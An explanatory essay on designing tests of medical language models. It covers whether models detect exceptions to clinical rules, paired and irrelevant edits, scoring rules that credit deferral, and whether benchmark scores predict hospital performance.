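Observed outcomes in a subgroup don't depend on anyone's opinion. If a calculator gives 100 people with some disorder a 12% risk and 24 of them have an event, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But with only ten such people, two or more would have an event about a third of the time even if 12% were correct, so the method is weak for rare disorders. Treatment can also hide an exception. If people with the disorder already get more intensive treatment, their event rate may look ordinary, and a researcher could wrongly conclude the disorder doesn't matter.

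### Why a test needs three kinds of case

Suppose a test-writer gives a model Ruth's notes with a QRISK3 score of 6%, too low for a routine statin offer. In a second version, the notes add that she has familial hypercholesterolaemia. In a third, they add that she has inherited colour blindness, which is also an unusual inherited condition but has no bearing on her heart. The right answer changes only in the second version. A model could get some of these cases right without understanding any of them:

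| What the model does | Ordinary case | Exception | Irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Always rejects the rule | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Rejects the rule whenever the notes contain something odd | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Rejects the rule only for a fact that matters | Right | Right | Right |

Matched pairs, such as those in MedEinst, detect the first two habits but not the third. The irrelevant edit must also be about as noticeable as the exception. If the third version of Ruth's notes added only that she owns a cat, a model that reacts to any rare diagnosis would still pass.

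### Edits that should not change the answer

Three studies from 2026 changed a detail that should not have affected the model's answer, and their results varied widely. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, changed only the patient's identity. They used six pain cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician, and presented each with eight combinations of race and sex, either stated or suggested by a name. They collected 58,080 responses from 17 models, some run at several settings. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, no average difference in pain rating exceeded 0.17 points out of 10. The results for how often a model offered an opioid were less precise, and differences of up to about 16 percentage points remain possible.

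A model can also change its answer when nothing in the case has changed. In the first part of the study, Ministral 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 19% of pairs of runs in which the patient's stated identity differed, and in 17% of pairs with an identical prompt. The 19% figure alone would therefore overstate the effect of identity. Any test based on edited cases needs a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt.

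Steady answers alone prove little, however. Llama 3.2 3B's pain rating for each of the six cases stayed the same whatever the patient's identity. But on the clinician's cases, where the reference answer was always the low dose of an opioid, the model chose the high dose more than 90% of the time.

*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* tested how unrelated facts affect a model's diagnosis by hiding different combinations of eight facts in each of 500 simulated cases and measuring how strongly five open models then favoured each diagnosis. Reviewers examined 130 combinations and judged 11 invalid, all involving findings that the patient did not have. For instance, "no recent travel" made models favour an asthma attack. The 11 in 130 is not an error rate, because the sample deliberately included many suspicious combinations.

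The same study shows why a test-writer has to decide which facts are irrelevant for each diagnosis, rather than rely on a general list. Removing information about the skin from one groin hernia case left the ranking of the diagnoses unchanged, because the skin has no bearing on a groin hernia. But lupus often causes rashes, so removing the same kind of information from a lupus case could change the diagnosis, as it should.

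The patient's way of speaking had the largest effect. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases as a clinician, as a patient worried about money and work, and as a patient who talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. Twelve open models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly when the clinician told the case, 54.6% when the worried patient did, and 53.1% when the patient who used metaphors did. In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and eight of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations. Eight had been right when the case just said "no hallucinations".

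These retellings changed more than the voice. The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical one, the model wrote them at a higher temperature, and most added some clinically relevant detail. But the drop in accuracy did not grow with the amount of added detail. Accuracy was still 6.8 points lower on the 84 retellings in which the model had also copied the original case word for word. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the models are sensitive to these retellings, which seems right. The largest model tested had 24 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading systems.

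Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed just 14% of the gap. Having each model first rewrite the account as a clinical summary and then answer from that summary halved the gap. This remedy could be risky for exceptions, because a decisive fact could be lost before the model answers. The summaries kept only 81% to 84% of the facts in the patients' accounts, compared with 96% for the clinical version, and about a third of them gave an age that the patient had not stated.

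The edit itself can also distort the measurement. *HealMed* (2026) compared models' answers to machine-translated medical questions with their answers after two bilingual experts corrected the wording. On the multiple-choice and text-comparison tasks, the corrections raised or lowered accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points in Zulu and 4.9 in Thai. A researcher who used only the machine translations might have attributed translation errors to the models.

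### Three models and the cost of a missed exception

Even with good cases, a model's score on a test depends on how many of the cases follow the rule and how many are exceptions. For example, model A might always follow the rule, model B might often report an exception where there is none, and model C might do so less often than B.

| Model | Ordinary cases right | Exceptions right | Score with equal numbers | Score with 2% exceptions |
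|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 98% |
| B | 40% | 90% | 65% | 41% |
| C | 90% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Model A, which never detects an exception, ranks last on accuracy when a test has equal numbers of exceptions and ordinary cases, but first when exceptions make up 2% of cases. Both rankings are correct for their mix of cases, so a single accuracy figure is of little use unless the mix is reported with it.

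The best model for a hospital also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of them exceptions, A misses all 20 exceptions and makes no other mistakes. C misses 6 exceptions and gets 98 ordinary cases wrong. C therefore catches 14 more exceptions than A but makes 98 more errors on ordinary cases, which is worthwhile only if a missed exception does more than seven times as much harm as a wrong ordinary answer. B is better than A only if that ratio of harms exceeds about 33, and better than C only if it exceeds about 122.

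The threshold also depends on how common exceptions are. If they make up 1% of cases, C beats A only when the cost ratio is above 14, but at 5% the ratio only has to be above 2.7. A test should therefore report accuracy on ordinary cases and on exceptions separately, so that each hospital can apply its own exception frequency and cost ratio. The two accuracies will hold at a hospital only if the test's exceptions resemble the ones it sees, and constructed exceptions may be easier to spot than real ones.

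### Giving credit for deferral

In many of these cases, the best response is to ask for a test or refer the patient to a specialist, but most benchmarks give no credit for that. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists widely used benchmarks, such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. It proposes that the instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers.

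*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a simple scoring rule of this kind. For a required confidence τ, the model gets

- 1 − τ for a correct answer,
- −τ for a wrong answer,
- 0 for deferring.

If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ, which simplifies to p − τ. Answering raises the expected score only when p is above τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer adds 0.15 and a mistake subtracts 0.85. A model that always defers scores zero, so any model worth using has to score higher than that.

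Suppose a fourth model, D, flags the same possible exceptions as C but defers on them instead of giving a different answer. Of 1,000 cases, it answers 882 correctly, misses 6 exceptions and defers on 112.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Deferred | Total at τ = 0.85 | Total at τ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always follows the rule) | 980 | 20 | 0 | 130.0 | 80.0 |
| D (defers when it suspects an exception) | 882 | 6 | 112 | 127.2 | 82.8 |
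| Always defers | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

D overtakes A at τ = 0.875, where a mistake loses seven times as many points as a correct answer earns. The ratio is again seven because D gives up 98 correct answers to avoid 14 mistakes. If A deferred on 112 randomly chosen cases, it would score about 71 at τ = 0.90. D scores 12 points higher than that, and this difference measures how well D chooses when to defer.

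Some researchers report coverage, the share of cases a model answers, together with its accuracy on those cases. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) does this after adding an "abstain" option to medical questions. A has 100% coverage and 98% accuracy, while D has 89% coverage and 99.3% accuracy. Plotting the error rate at every level of coverage shows the full trade-off between answering more cases and making fewer errors. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a test on scientific claims and biomedical abstracts, the models' overall accuracy barely differed, but errors fell sharply when they could skip the questions they were least confident about.

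How often a model abstains is a poor measure by itself. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models, with a prompt that stated a scoring rule equivalent to a required confidence level. At 75%, all 12 scored worse than if they had always abstained. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The wording of the prompt therefore affected abstention far more than the required confidence did. Larger models may do better, but Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier study also scored below constant abstention at 75% and 90%, even though they abstained more as the required confidence rose.

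Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, using a corrected estimate of its confidence. When the correction was fitted on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, less familiar set, the result at the 75% threshold was again worse than always abstaining. Confidence estimates, like risk scores, may need recalibration for each new population of questions.

The most useful comparison is between deferral rates on exceptions, ordinary cases and irrelevant edits. D defers on 70% of exceptions and 10% of ordinary cases. If it also deferred on 60% of irrelevant edits, it would mostly be reacting to anything unusual. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) similarly recommends checking whether a model's errors are concentrated among the cases it declines. In that study, physicians abstained more as questions got harder, but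 the models used abstention differently.

### Noticing the fact, rejecting the rule and giving the right answer

A model can give the correct answer without noticing the exception. Ruth's test case should therefore use the score of 6%, because at 12% a model would suggest a statin whether or not it had spotted her disorder. A model can fail at three points: it may not notice the diagnosis in her notes, it may mention the diagnosis but still treat the 6% as valid, or it may say that the calculator doesn't apply but recommend the wrong treatment.

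*Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scored similar steps separately at 240 decision points in 40 real patient histories. At each point, the model had to pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's current state and choose the next actions. Each step received an F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the items on a reference list and adds few others. The median F1 across 12 models was 48% for evidence, 18% for the patient's state and 12% for actions. Models that were better at finding evidence were only somewhat more likely to be better at choosing actions (rank correlation 0.37).

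The fall from 48% to 12% exaggerates the models' difficulty in acting on what they find, because picking items from a record is easier than writing an action that matches someone else's list. Three physicians completed 50 of the decision points under the same conditions and scored 19 percentage points above the models' average for actions. If the models did about as well on those 50 as on the rest, the physicians scored only about 30%. GPT-4o also drafted the reference lists before a panel of 20 physicians reviewed them, which may have biased the panel towards its choices. The physicians' higher scores are still good evidence that the models were worse than the physicians at choosing actions.

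Other studies have found the same gap in smaller tests. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer care, found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, the models' reasoning mentioned the correct next step but their final decision did not follow it. This often happened when a guideline allowed several treatments and the model listed the right one, then asked for more information. That request deserves credit as deferral only if the information could change the choice. *GAPS* (2025) found that models were much worse at applying medical knowledge to a patient than at explaining it, and often left out key qualifiers when they applied it.

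Ashrafi and Daneshjou tested the last step almost in isolation by including the database's statement about resistance in the prompt. Seven models still endorsed the drug in 6% to 23% of resistant cases. Most of these endorsements were "consider" rather than a strong recommendation, which can be reasonable when the evidence of resistance is weak.

Asking first whether anything in Ruth's notes makes the calculator unsuitable gives the model a hint. It is better to ask for the decision first and then, in a separate conversation, ask whether the rule applies and why. A model that fails the first question but passes the second can recognise the exception when prompted, and a doctor could use that ability by asking whether the rule applies.

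### Whether a test score predicts anything in a hospital

Psychologists have long asked whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is named after. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that researchers rarely check this for medical tests of language models. Of the 100 most cited papers on language models in medicine, 60% relied on tests built from medical exams.

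One study checked the MedQA test against hospital records. It matched each exam question to ten real patients whose notes contained the drug or diagnosis given as the correct answer, then asked the models about those patients. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the real cases. Llama 3 got 54% of the questions and 48% of the cases right. When GPT-4 had answered an exam question correctly, its accuracy on the matching patients was 29%, barely above its overall rate.

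The comparison is rough because two patients with the same diagnosis can pose very different problems, the exam offered answer options while the notes did not, and GPT-4 often declined to answer questions about real notes. The models are also old. But researchers could apply the same check to tests of exceptions by asking whether models that do well on mARC or MedEinst also catch exceptions in hospital notes. Alaa and colleagues expect tests of the same ability to rank models in a similar order, though the conflicting results from mARC and MedEinst give some reason for doubt here.

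A valid test must also cover the range of patients it is meant to represent. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to classify most of 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. Only 4.6% were explicitly about people over 65 and 6.4% about children. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5%, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of US doctors' office visits. Text copied from medical records appeared in 0.6%.

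Doctor visits may be the wrong comparison for questions that people type into a chatbot, and many older people who ask a question don't state their age. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide little evidence on whether models do worse for the missing groups. This lack of evidence matters for exceptions because older people with several diseases and medicines are among the patients whom general rules are most likely to fit badly.

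Some critics would abandon constructed tests and measure how models affect real care. Alaa and colleagues reply that this usually requires a hospital to install the model first, which most researchers cannot arrange, and that simulated patients are just another constructed test. Singh and colleagues add that only paired versions of a case can reveal sensitivity to how a patient speaks, since a real patient tells the story once. Constructed cases also help because exceptions can be rare. If 2% of patients are exceptions, a researcher would have to go through about 10,000 records to find 200, and would need a reliable way to recognise each one.

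Alaa and colleagues propose a compromise in which hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. For exceptions, a hospital could collect cases where a doctor set a rule aside and a later test proved the doctor right, then check whether the models that score best on constructed cases also do best on these. This collection would leave out every exception the doctors missed.
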